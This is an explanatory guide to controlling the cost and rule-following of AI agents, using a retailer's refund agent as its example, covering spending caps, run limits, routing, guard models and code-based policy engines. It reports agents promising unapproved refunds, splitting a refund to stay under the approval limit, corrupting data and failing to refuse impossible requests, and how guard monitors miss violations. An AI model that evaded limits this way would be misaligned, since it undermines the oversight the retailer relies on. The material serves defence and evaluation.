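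This is a fair way to compare models, but it can understate what a company pays. If the retailer's support staff keep one session open all day, each refund will include the context of all the earlier ones, and the provider will charge for it. Arena's figures also give the cost per task whether or not the task succeeded. The retailer could use Arena's method to compare models in live use. It could also check the total against its invoice and start a new session for each customer.

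## Limiting what agents and staff spend in live use

A company that knows what one refund costs can still be surprised by its monthly bill. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey*, reports an explanation that two partners at the consultancy McKinsey gave in September 2026. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens in 2023, and models about as good now cost a fraction of that. But companies have agents do far more work, such as rereading and rewriting whole codebases, and AI vendors keep part of the savings as higher margins. According to figures from the consultancy Bain, cited by Rogelberg (2026) in *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*, token costs halved in the year to December 2025 while use grew by 450%. Together, these changes would have raised spending to about 2.75 times its earlier level.

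McKinsey's partners tell leaders to track each task's running cost, the agent's success rate and the time people spend checking its work, instead of the cost per token. As a rule of thumb, an agent can be worth using if its success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time the job takes by hand. If an hour's work takes six minutes to check, a success rate above 10% could be enough.

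That rule fails for refunds. David Tepper, who runs the AI cost-measurement company Pay-i, points out in McKinsey's *Cost versus value* that it assumes a failure does no damage. Adding the time needed to undo a mistake gives:

Minimum success rate = (checking time + recovery time) / (time by hand + recovery time)

Suppose a refund takes an employee six minutes by hand, or one minute to check if an agent does it. To break even on employee time, the agent needs to succeed 17% of the time if failed refunds only have to be redone by hand, and 86% of the time if each one also takes 30 minutes to put right.

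### How a gateway tracks spending

The retailer can collect these costs by sending every model call through its gateway. The harness labels each call with the team (support), the product (the refund agent), the task (the ticket number) and the run. The provider's reply includes the number of tokens read, cached and written. The gateway multiplies those counts by the day's prices and stores the result with the labels. Adding up the records by ticket gives the cost per task, and adding them up by team gives each team's total. The retailer can show managers their team's total (showback) or deduct it from their budgets (chargeback).

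Uber's gateway handles more than 100 million requests a day for over 800 internal projects, and each request carries a credential that can be traced to a person, according to Port's *Inside the Software Factory*.

The price table needs dates because prices change. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that the cost of one coding task fell by 42% when Anthropic cut the price of cache reads on Fable 5.1 from $1.00 to $0.25 per million tokens. A gateway still using the old price would overstate that task's cost by 72%.

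At the end of the month, the finance team compares the gateway's total with the provider's invoice. A gap could come from a discount or a missed price change, but it could also mean that some calls never went through the gateway.

### Where the tracking breaks down

Such gaps are common. McKinsey's *The cost of intelligence* (July 2026) says that 20% to 30% of a company's AI spending is often unaccounted for, because different teams buy from different vendors under different contracts. When an employee puts a chatbot subscription on a company card, there is an expense claim but no record of tokens or tasks. New tools solve part of this problem. One that the finance software company Ramp launched in July shows spending across several AI providers on a single dashboard, according to PYMNTS's *Finance Teams Are Done Flying Blind on AI Costs* (2026). But nobody can say how much of a flat monthly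 fee went to a single task, such as one refund.

Calls can also reach the gateway without labels, for example from an engineer's test script. It is safer to reject unlabelled calls only in testing and charge live ones to the access key's owner, because rejecting live calls could stop a refund over one missing label.

Shared context makes even labelled costs misleading. If the refund agent's instructions are 5,000 tokens long, storing them in the cache for the first ticket of the morning costs 1.25 cents on Sonnet 5, and reading them for a ticket two minutes later costs 0.1 cents. Neither figure is the true cost of the instructions, so the retailer should compare averages over many tickets.

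Costs are harder to track when agents start other agents. Tepper says that an agent uses about three and a half different models per task on average, often from different providers. Unless each new agent inherits the ticket number from the one that started it, the ticket will show only part of the cost. The retailer also has to decide when a task ends, and whether it is a new task if the customer writes back two days later because her money hasn't arrived. Counting every reply within, say, two weeks as part of the old task stops an agent from looking cheap by closing tickets too early.

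### What happened when companies ranked staff by tokens

Before companies limited AI use, many pushed staff to use more of it, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Gil Luria, an analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, argues that most people won't change how they work without an incentive, but that people rewarded for using a resource will use more of it whether or not that helps (Roytburg, 2026, *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*).

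Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard that scored staff on their activity on the company's Kiro developer platform. Some employees set agents to work on pointless tasks to climb the ranking, which raised Amazon's costs, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29, 2026. The company told Fortune (2026) that only some employees had used KiroRank and that Amazon discourages using token counts to measure developers' productivity.

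Amazon said in its official announcement that it ended the ranking because it had achieved its goal of encouraging AI use, but several employees told 404 Media they suspected that cheating and waste had prompted the decision. One admitted cheating after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI." LatestLY's *Amazon AI Leaderboard Shut Down* reports that Amazon now tracks "normalised deployments" instead, which should be a closer measure of finished work.

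At Meta, an employee built a similar ranking of about 85,000 workers, who together used more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, an average of about 700 million each. The ranking came down after the technology news site The Information reported on it. 404 Media found that Salesforce was still ranking its teams after Amazon had stopped.

### The case for capping each employee's spending

Uber also ranked its engineers by AI use, and it spent its 2026 AI budget within the first few months of the year. The programmer Simon Willison found this unsurprising, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become (Willison, 2026). By June, Uber had limited every employee to $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The limit applies to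 each tool separately, so an engineer who uses both Cursor and Claude Code can spend $3,000 a month, though later articles often describe the limit as $1,500 per engineer. The cap covers only coding agents, and employees can exceed it with permission in some cases.

Supporters of caps can argue that spending by the token has no built-in approval step. An employee who wants a $3,000 laptop has to ask for it, but one who leaves several agents running can spend as much without asking. A cap adds that step, and if it is high enough, most people will never notice it. Section, which sells software for managing AI adoption, analysed its customers' October 2026 bills in *How much are companies spending on AI inference?*. The average company spent about $150 a month per AI user, a tenth of Uber's limit on one tool. The top 5% of users typically accounted for 35% to 50% of the bill.

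A company may also not know what the extra spending buys. In May, Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said it was very hard to connect the company's AI use to an increase in useful features for customers. A spending cap at least limits the possible loss until a company can make that connection.

Some other caps are much tighter. Apple cut the daily limit for some engineers from $300 to $200 in October, according to *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026). It plans to go as low as $25 for some teams, whose members would need approval from senior leadership to spend more, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026). A $25 limit could stop ordinary agent work as well as waste, and approvals also take time.

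### The case against rationing

In *Our AI agent experience* (Mohen and Cohen, 2026), a commentary for Fortune, the investors Joe Mohen and Robert Cohen argue that companies are worrying about the wrong risk, because a company that overspends can recover the next quarter but one that is left behind can't. They would compare the cost of a finished piece of work with and without AI, instead of asking how many tokens each employee should get.

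Their best example is a website for one of their portfolio companies. An agency quoted $60,000, but three employees who had never built a website made one in three days with a few hundred dollars' worth of tokens. The comparison leaves out nine days of staff time, but even at $500 a day that adds only $4,500. A tight token limit could have blocked the project to save a few hundred dollars. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, makes a similar case for heavy users, saying that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and became five to ten times more productive.

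The people reporting these successes chose which ones to tell, and they give no count of the projects that used as many tokens and produced nothing. Mohen and Cohen also give no evidence that a company with a generous cap falls behind for good. Their argument works best against low, uniform limits like Accenture's. Since October, the consulting firm has centrally funded only $29 a month of Claude use for many employees, and a client project or team has to pay for the rest. Accenture denies that this is a firm limit on access. But Cox (2026), in *Accenture Tells Employees They Can Now Spend Only $29 on Claude*, quotes an employee who was spending $500 to $1,000 a month on a tool for several clients.

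Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, suggests removing waste as another alternative to rationing. In August he said that costs had fallen as adoption grew because "we've treated efficiency as an engineering problem rather than a budget problem". Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that engineers now see the running cost of a session as they work, and that Uber keeps cached context for an hour instead of five minutes. According to Uber's engineering post, the cost per 1,000 requests fell almost 34% from its peak with the model held constant (Uber). This is good evidence of less waste per request, but it doesn't show whether Uber could have done without its caps, which were already in place by June.

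### Sending easy work to cheaper models

Supporters of routing would keep the same work but change which model does it. A router, usually part of the gateway, sends easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model, so staff don't have to ask for permission or know which model to choose. At Uber, a code review costs at most $0.30 with an open-weight model, compared with $0.50 to $2.50 with the leading closed models, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

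AT&T processes an average of 45 billion tokens a day and routes each turn of a conversation separately. Its chief data and AI officer, Andy Markus, reports savings of "as much as 90%" in *The Tokenomics Equation* (Markus, 2026). The Information put the savings at up to 56% for coding and some other advanced tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source*. Both figures are maximums, so the average saving could be much smaller.

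Switching models halfway through a task can raise the cost, because the new model has no cached context. If a conversation has reached 50,000 tokens on Fable 5.2 and the next reply will be 1,000 tokens, staying costs 1 cent for the cached context and 4 cents for the reply. Moving to Sonnet 5 costs 12.5 cents to store the context again and 1 cent for the reply. Sonnet then saves 3 cents on each reply, so the switch pays off only if at least four replies remain. AT&T's router takes caching into account for this reason.

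A cheaper model can also create more work for people. In customer service at banks, tokens often make up only 20% to 25% of an agent's variable costs and human oversight 70% to 75%, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*. Halving the token bill would save about 11% of the total, and a 15% increase in oversight would cancel that saving. The retailer should route a type of request to a cheap model only after it has passed arena tests on the same tickets.

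### Monthly budgets and limits on single runs

All three approaches mostly concern spending over weeks or months, but a single agent can overspend within an hour. Tepper notes that an ordinary workflow has a fixed maximum number of model calls, while a true agent decides what to call and for how long as it works, so its cost per task has no upper bound.

A monthly budget limits total spending but reacts too slowly to stop one bad run. If it cuts off all spending once the money is gone, it also stops every normal refund until the next month. A run limit stops only the attempt that reaches it, but it doesn't control the number of attempts. With 10,000 refunds a month at 6 cents each, the retailer would expect to spend $600, but a limit of 25 cents per run would still allow $2,500. The retailer needs both limits, and the monthly budget should alert a manager well before it blocks anything.

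Suppose the supervisor has approved the $260 refund for the coffee machine, and the agent sends the payment. The payment system times out. The agent looks up the payment, sees "pending", and looks again. With the same prices and token counts as the five-call refund that cost 4.1 cents, and a cache that never expires, the loop costs:

| Model calls | Total cost |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.1 cents |
| 15 | 11.5 cents |
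| 50 | 53 cents |
| 200 | $5.09 |
| 500 | $27.71 |

At six seconds a call, the agent reaches 500 calls in 50 minutes. If the same fault affected 40 refunds overnight, they would cost $1,108, nearly twice the month's expected bill.

If successful refunds in the arena almost never need more than 12 calls, a step limit of 15 would stop this loop at 11.5 cents. A dollar limit guards against individual steps that cost too much. If one lookup returned 100,000 tokens of old orders, adding them to the conversation would cost 25 cents. The harness should estimate the cost of each call before sending it, because a check afterwards can't prevent the charge. Any agents that the refund agent starts should share its 25-cent limit, because ten agents with separate limits could spend $2.50.

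Stopping the agent at this point is risky because nobody knows whether the customer has been paid. Restarting the task could pay her twice. When a run reaches its limit, the harness should therefore:

1. Block any new payment, but leave the one already sent alone.
2. Look up that payment by its unique reference number, which also lets the payment system recognise and refuse a duplicate.
3. Save the order, the approval and the payment status on the ticket.
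4. Pass the ticket to an employee and send the customer a prewritten message that a person is finishing her refund.

Ordinary code can do all of this without another model call, so it works even when the run has no money left.

The limit must allow for normal variation. The 30-fold differences that Bai and colleagues found were extreme cases, and the usual spread may be much smaller. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), token use on coding tasks varied by a factor of only 1.34 between runs of the same instructions. A single trial run costing 11 cents reduced the error in predicting spending on a new task from 161% to about 36%. Reducing a full specification to a plain description raised token use by 29.7%, so some expensive runs need better instructions rather than a lower limit.

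### Measuring whether a cap saves money

The retailer can test whether its cap works by letting a random sample of runs continue past the limit, under supervision, and counting how many succeed. A lower bill isn't enough evidence, because switching the agents off would also lower it.

Suppose the 25-cent limit stops 200 runs a month, and each would otherwise have spent another 40 cents. The limit saves $80 in model costs. If 30% of those runs would have succeeded, employees have to finish 60 refunds that the agent could have handled. That costs $180 at $3 each, for a net loss of $100. If only 10% would have succeeded, the extra work costs $60 and the limit saves $20 overall. The limit breaks even if about 13% of the stopped runs would have succeeded, or 80 / (200 × 3).

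The retailer could first introduce a staff cap in some randomly chosen teams and compare the amount and quality of their finished work, and their cost per successful task, with the other teams' results. If spending falls and the amount of good work doesn't, the cap is removing waste. The comparison should include time spent waiting for approvals and any spending that has moved elsewhere. At Accenture, some employees responded to the $29 limit by trying to upgrade to a premium plan, which includes $250 of use a week, so that their projects wouldn't have to pay.

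## Writing business rules for a model to read and apply

A spending limit stops an agent that runs for too long, but a short, cheap run can still break the retailer's rules. An agent can tell a customer that her $260 is on its way before any supervisor has approved it, in a single model call that costs less than a cent.

Most general safety filters would let that message through because nothing in it is offensive or dangerous. These filters are usually guard models, separate models that judge whether a message or action breaks a written policy. Their developers train them on fixed categories of harm, such as violence, self-harm and hate speech, so business rules need their own checks. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested one such filter, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, on 267 conversations in which a chatbot had broken a custom rule. The filter caught six of them, even though its input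 included the rules.

### What a wrong refund promise cost Air Canada

A company can also be liable for such a promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because its policy excluded applications after travel. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

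Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and found the airline responsible for all information on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

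The case concerned wrong information rather than an unauthorised payment, and a small-claims ruling in one province doesn't settle the law elsewhere. The reasoning still matters to the retailer because Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Test results for each refund rule would be good evidence of that care, though Rivers did not have to decide how much testing is enough.

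### The case for rules in plain language

Supporters of plain-language rules want the people who understand a policy to write it. A refund supervisor can draft a rule, see how a model applies it and correct the wording without waiting for an engineer to retrain a model. A model can also apply a rule to cases that nobody listed. For example, a rule against promising a refund before approval should cover "consider it done" and the same promise in Spanish.

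Uber has published the most detailed evidence from live use. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model that checks each customer's request and each agent's reply against plain-language lists of what that agent may do. In a test on 2,000 messages, the guard caught 57.3% of those outside the agent's job when it had only a general description of the agent. Adding a list of permitted requests and replies raised this to 83.3%, and one revision of the wording raised it to 93.5%. The guard wrongly blocked less than 4% of legitimate messages throughout. A list of forbidden requests on its own caught only 14.5%, because nobody can list everything that an agent shouldn't do.

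These results show that better wording can improve a guard without retraining. But the guard checks messages rather than the agent's actions, so the results don't show that it could enforce a refund limit.

### Turning a page of policy into tests

Suppose the retailer's refund page reads as follows:

> Customers can return any item within 30 days for a full refund. We refund damaged items at any time. Sale items are final. The support agent can refund up to $200 without approval. Please be generous with loyal customers.

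New employees can follow this page because they can ask a colleague when something is unclear. An agent may simply choose an interpretation and carry on. Before anyone writes a test, the staff responsible for the policy should mark four kinds of problem:

- Scope: the page doesn't mention items from other sellers on the retailer's website, or whether a refund includes the delivery charge.
- Exceptions: damaged items are exempt from the 30-day limit, but presumably not from the $200 limit.
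- Conflicts: a sale item that arrives broken is both refundable at any time and final.
- Missing definitions: the 30 days could start at the order or at delivery, and the $200 could apply to each payment or each order. "Loyal" and "generous" have no testable meaning.

A rule may also forbid even attempting an action, or only completing it. Feng and colleagues point out that this distinction can change the verdict when an agent's tool call fails. If the agent tries to pay $260 and the payment is declined, the retailer has to know whether the attempt counts as a violation.

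Suppose the retailer decides that the $200 limit covers all refunds on an order, that damage overrides the sale rule, and that the line about loyal customers is advice on tone. The engineers can then write separate rules, each with test cases:

| Rule | Permitted | Forbidden | Borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without approval, refunds on one order may total at most $200, including delivery. | Refund $180. | Refund $260, or $130 twice. | Refund a $190 item and its $15 delivery charge. Forbidden, because the total is $205. |
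| An undamaged item qualifies if it was not on sale and the customer asks within 30 days of delivery. | The customer asks on day 12. | The customer asks on day 45. | The customer asks on day 30 and the agent replies on day 31. Permitted. |
| An item that arrived damaged qualifies at any time, on sale or not. | Refund a sale kettle that arrived broken. | Refund a sale kettle because the customer dislikes the colour. | The box is dented but the kettle works. Ask a supervisor. |
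| The agent may not promise a refund that still needs approval. | "I've asked a supervisor and will write again tomorrow." | "Your $260 is on its way." | "You should be fine." Forbidden, because the customer may rely on it. |

Some tickets should test two rules together. The cracked coffee machine qualifies for a refund because it arrived damaged, but the agent still needs approval because the refund is $260. If two supervisors label a case differently, the retailer should rewrite the rule before it counts a wrong answer on that case against a model.

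A policy engine, which is ordinary software that applies exact rules, is well suited to checking the $200 total. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025) describes a way to compile policy documents into such code. The rule about promises needs a model, because no list could include every phrase that amounts to a promise.

### Letting a model draft the rules

A company with hundreds of pages of policy may want a model to write the first draft of its rules. In *Policy-as-Prompt*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) describe a system they built at the data storage company Pure Storage. One model searches design documents and code for sentences that set a rule, then sorts them into permitted and forbidden inputs and outputs. Another model checks its choices. The system adds examples from the documents and turns the result into instructions for a guard model. Security engineers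 then approve the draft, ask for changes to its wording, or reject it so that the system can produce a new one from corrected documents.

Models can miss many of the rules they are asked to extract. Kholkar and Ahuja compared rules extracted by models with ones that security engineers had written for two internal applications. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53.3% of the rules for a human resources application and 19.4% for a security one. Newer models should do better than o1, but a missing rule will still be harder to notice than a badly worded one. The retailer's reviewers should therefore check the draft against the original page, sentence by sentence.

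Using the finished instructions, GPT-4o judged 70% to 73% of inputs and 68% to 71% of outputs correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this useful as a first check, with a person reviewing doubtful cases. The tests included deliberate attacks, which ordinary customers rarely attempt. Even so, a guard that misjudged more than a quarter of the retailer's messages would create more work than it saved.

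### Rules in the agent's own instructions

The simplest place to put the finished rules is in the agent's instructions. This needs no extra model call, and an agent given the approval rule from the start can ask a supervisor before it writes to the customer. The weakness is that the same model has to complete the task and decide whether the rules allow it.

ServiceNow, which makes software for running IT and personnel departments, built a test of how well agents do that work. Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) argue in *EnterpriseOps-Gym* that earlier tests missed the strict access rules of real office work and the way changes persist from one step to the next. The test contains 1,150 tasks in eight business areas, which agents carry out in simulated systems with invented data. Code then checks the final state of the databases, including whether the agent followed policy and whether it changed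 anything the task didn't require.

In one example from Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), an agent prepares for an audit. Among other things, it must create a folder with exactly four documents and mark two technical incidents as resolved but not closed. If it closes the incidents, it fails the whole task, even if everything else is right.

In the results Artificial Analysis published in July 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks. Scores were lowest for work with many policies, at 26% in human resources and 28% in IT service management, compared with 58% for email. Anthropic has since released newer models.

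These scores don't measure rule-following alone, because an agent can also fail by forgetting a document. A summary of *EnterpriseOps-Gym* offers more direct evidence. Most systems failed to refuse requests that were impossible or against policy, and they often corrupted data by attempting them. Performance nearly doubled when the agents received the step-by-step plan a human expert would use. The retailer may therefore get better results from "add up the refunds on the order, get approval if the total exceeds $200, then pay" than from the limit alone.

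To measure rule-following separately, Mehta proposes a policy adherence score:

Policy adherence score = 1 − (policy violations / policy-critical actions)

The six agents in Mehta's tests, all built on older models, scored between 0.82 and 0.93, which means they committed 7 to 18 violations for every 100 actions to which a policy applied.

The score depends heavily on which actions count. Suppose a candidate pays 200 refunds during testing, including 20 above the $200 approval limit, and five of those 20 lack approval. Its score on the approval rule is 0.975 if every refund counts as policy-critical, but 0.75 if only refunds above the limit do. The lower figure is more useful because the candidate could not have broken the approval rule on a $40 refund. The score also gives a clumsy promise the same weight as an unauthorised payment, so the retailer should list the violations beside it, along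 with any permitted refunds the candidate failed to make.

### Rules that a separate guard model checks

A guard model has no task to finish and no customer to satisfy. It receives the policy and a record of what the agent has done or is about to do, and it returns a verdict. The retailer can keep the same guard when it changes the agent's model. The price is an extra call and the risk of false blocks, which are permitted messages or actions that the guard wrongly stops. Pal and colleagues measure this risk as follows:

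False-block rate = permitted messages blocked / all permitted messages

In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) trained guard models to apply whatever rules a company gives them. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, including a ban on discounts and a 60-day limit on returns. With the help of language models, they expanded these to 5,000 rules, combined them into 40,000 policies and generated a conversation for each policy. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations based on handwritten descriptions of how the chatbot keeps or breaks the policy, and its longest policy has 91 rules.

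Hoover and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) with the share of violations caught (recall). Five earlier guard models scored between 13.1 and 51.1 out of 100 on DynaBench. LlamaGuard3 had the lowest score, but it scored 84.2 on HarmBench, a test of conventional harms. DynaGuard-8B scored 73.1 on DynaBench, slightly higher than the general-purpose model GPT-4o-mini, which scored 70.1.

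AdaGuard applies the same idea to agents that use tools. Feng and colleagues collected records of agents at work and made altered copies. In some copies they changed the policy and kept the action, so that sending a particular document went from permitted to forbidden. In others they changed the action and kept the policy. A model trained on such pairs can't learn to predict the verdict from the action alone. Their test set, AdaptiveSafety, has 1,000 examples.

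Feng and colleagues ran several guards on both test sets. The false-block rates in this table follow from their published precision and recall:

| Guard | Test set | Correct verdicts | Violations caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | AdaptiveSafety | 89.5% | 82.2% | 3.2% |
| AdaGuard-8B | DynaBench | 76.8% | 74.9% | 21.4% |
| DynaGuard-8B | AdaptiveSafety | 64.1% | 73.0% | 44.8% |
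| DynaGuard-8B | DynaBench | 80.1% | 68.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | AdaptiveSafety | 76.1% | 93.8% | 41.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | DynaBench | 83.1% | 74.9% | 9.1% |

About half the examples in each set are violations, so random guessing would be right about 50% of the time. AdaGuard-8B and DynaGuard-8B each do much better on their own developers' test, probably because its examples resemble their training data. The false-block rate changes most between the two tests. DynaGuard-8B wrongly flagged 9% of the permitted examples in DynaBench but 45% of those in AdaptiveSafety, which include tool use that its training didn't focus on.

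A guard's published accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle the retailer's refund rules. DynaBench is also less ambiguous than most company policies. Its builders tried to make every test example clear, and annotators who checked 25 of them agreed on all 25. Feng and colleagues advise companies to test a guard on the policies it will enforce and to keep people involved in consequential decisions.

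A guard can also reach the right verdict without applying the rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took examples that broke a rule and deleted that rule from the policy, which made the examples permissible. DynaGuard-8B correctly changed its verdict in 36% of cases, compared with 64% for the general-purpose model Qwen3-4B, or 82% when it reasoned in writing first. On another test set, reordering the rules lowered DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%.

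This weakens the claim that staff can change a rule just by editing a sentence. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a numerical limit. Its guard gives separate verdicts on whether an action complies with the rule and whether it is safe. When the limit on keeping data was cut from 90 days to 30, the compliance verdict still approved all six actions that the new limit forbade. The safety verdict caught all six, but it also flagged six cases of keeping data for 14 days, which the rule allowed. If the retailer raises its limit from $200 to $300, it should check that an unapproved $260 refund now passes and an unapproved $350 refund still fails.

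Guards can help a model correct violations as well as block them. Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard explain each violation to a small model, Ministral-8B, which then tried again. Ministral-8B's accuracy on an instruction-following test rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. The retailer could use these explanations to correct an email before sending it, but they are little help once the agent has sent a payment.

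### How much time the checks add

A guard that can block a message has to finish checking it before the customer sees it, and written reasoning slows the check. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took an average of 8.4 seconds per verdict when it reasoned in writing and 0.24 seconds when it didn't.

Li and colleagues' method, Latent Policy Guardrails (LPG), replaces most of the written reasoning with ten steps of internal calculation, after which the model writes only a short verdict naming any broken rules. It took 0.75 seconds on average and was right 84.5% of the time across two test sets, compared with 71.1% for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. However, LPG had trained on material from both datasets. On a harder version of DynaBench, with reordered and deleted rules, it scored 72.2%, barely above DynaGuard-8B's 71.8%.

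Jev-Guard is a small classifier that chooses between fixed answers and writes no text, and one safety check takes about 58 milliseconds. A full review averages 240 milliseconds, because the model also has to find the relevant policy and decide separately whether the action may go ahead. Reviewing all five steps of the coffee machine refund would add about 1.2 seconds with Jev-Guard and 42 seconds with Qwen3-4B's written reasoning. A drawback of Jev-Guard is that the separate decision doesn't use the detailed policy the model has just found, so editing that policy changes the diagnosis but not whether the agent can act.

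Hu and colleagues also compared Jev-Guard's permission check with a language model in simulated office, banking and travel tasks. Jev-Guard's review took 1.33 seconds per ordinary task and the language model's took 4.80, but agents completed 51 of 64 tasks under Jev-Guard and 57 under the language model. With so few tasks, the difference in completed tasks could be due to chance. The researchers found no policy violations with either guard or without one, so the experiment can't show that the guards prevented any.

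### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate guard can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month and breaks a rule in 50 of them. The guard performs as well as AdaGuard-8B did on its own test set, catching 82.2% of violations with a false-block rate of 3.2%:

| | Guard blocks | Guard allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule broken | 41 | 9 | 50 |
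| Permitted | 318 | 9,632 | 9,950 |
| Total | 359 | 9,641 | 10,000 |

Of the 359 alarms, 318 are false, or 89%. On the test set, 96% of AdaGuard-8B's alarms were correct, because half of the examples were violations. If v is the share of actions that break a rule, c the share of violations the guard catches and f the false-block rate, then:

Share of alarms that are correct = vc / (vc + (1 − v)f)

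When violations are rare, reducing false blocks raises the share of correct alarms more than catching extra violations does. If the guard caught all 50 violations, 14% of its alarms would be correct, up from 11%. Halving the false-block rate instead would raise the share to 20%. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guard wrongly blocks less than 1% of permitted messages in live use and wrongly allows less than 2% of those it should stop. If the retailer's guard had error rates of 1% and 2%, about two thirds of its alarms would still be false.

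Whether this is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If the guard cancels the refund, 318 customers a month lose money they were owed. If a supervisor spends two minutes reviewing each alarm instead, the reviews take 12 hours a month and cost about $359 at $30 an hour, or just under $9 for each violation caught. That is cheap if the violations are unauthorised payments of more than $200, but probably too much if most are clumsy phrases. Because nearly nine in ten alarms are false, supervisors may also start approving refunds without reading the cases.

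To measure its false-block rate before the guard affects any customers, the retailer can do what Uber does and first run new rules in shadow mode, where the guard records verdicts on live messages but blocks nothing. At Uber, a stronger model judges a sample of the messages without seeing the guard's verdicts. People then review the cases where the two models disagree, along with some where they agree. This works well for finding false blocks but less well for missed violations. With nine violations among 9,641 allowed refunds, a random sample of 200 would probably contain none, so the retailer still needs test cases known to break the rules.

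## Enforcing business rules in code before an agent acts

Checking the $200 limit requires no judgment, because ordinary software can add up the refunds on an order and see whether they exceed $200 before any money is sent. A line of code can do this correctly every time, so it is a better choice than a guard model that misses one violation in six.

The case for enforcing rules in code gets stronger as tasks get longer. In *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Mzekandaba (2026) reports a calculation by Matt Garman, chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells software for this purpose. Garman calculated that an agent that goes wrong in 0.1% of steps has only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error (0.999^1000 is nearer 37%). This assumes that errors are independent and that any one of them makes the task fail. At that error rate, a five-step refund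 would succeed 99.5% of the time, but a company handling 10,000 refunds a month would still get about 50 wrong.

A check in code also doesn't depend on what led the agent to its decision. If an angry email convinces the agent that a customer deserves $260 immediately, the software still receives a request for $260 without approval. AWS adds the sensible condition that the rules must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A refund limit easily meets that condition, but a thousand overlapping rules might not.

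### From a proposed refund to a decision

A language model can't move money by itself. It writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in fields such as the order number and the amount. The policy engine sits between the agent and the payment system, and each refund goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a refund of $260 on the coffee machine order.
2. The engine identifies the agent and the customer, then looks up the order, earlier refunds and any approval.
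3. It applies the rules and allows the call, refuses it or holds it for a supervisor.
4. It logs the decision and returns the result, so that the agent can write an accurate email.

The facts in the second step should come from the company's own records. If the agent supplied the amount already refunded, its mistakes would become the engine's mistakes. The retailer's rule could look like this:

```
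When the agent asks to refund AMOUNT on ORDER:

  refuse if the caller is not the refund agent
  refuse if ORDER does not belong to this customer
  refuse if AMOUNT is not above zero

  TOTAL = AMOUNT + all earlier refunds on ORDER, paid or pending

  refuse if TOTAL is more than the customer paid for ORDER
  allow  if TOTAL is $200 or less
  allow  if a supervisor has approved refunds on ORDER up to TOTAL
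  otherwise hold the request and ask a supervisor
```

If an agent splits the refund as candidate C did, the engine allows the first $130 but holds the second, which would bring the total to $260. With refunds of $25 each, it would hold the ninth. The engine has to count pending refunds and process one request per order at a time, because it could otherwise check two simultaneous requests against a total of zero. The supervisor approves a total for the order rather than a single payment, so the agent can't use the same approval twice.

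### How Amazon's AgentCore Policy applies such rules

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy is a commercial policy engine that checks the calls agents make to their tools through AWS's gateway. It became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). It blocks every call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides any rule that permits it. Engineers write the rules in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. They can also describe a rule in English, and AWS's software drafts the code and flags rules that are too loose or too strict.

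The simplest Cedar rules can't enforce the retailer's limit. AWS's *Schema constraints* explains that a rule can use the caller's identity, the tool and the values in the tool's fields. Such a rule can't use the customer's record or earlier refunds, so it would allow both of candidate C's payments.

AWS fixed part of this in 2026 with Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can take an agent's earlier actions into account (InfoQ, *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, 2026). An example rule in AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* adds up an agent's money transfers over five minutes and blocks the one that brings the total to 3,000. The retailer could adapt it to add up refunds on the same order. Another rule, in AWS's *Temporal policies*, permits a sale of shares only if somebody approved the same stock and the same number of shares within the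 past hour. The engine can only allow or refuse an action, so "holding" a refund means refusing it until someone approves it.

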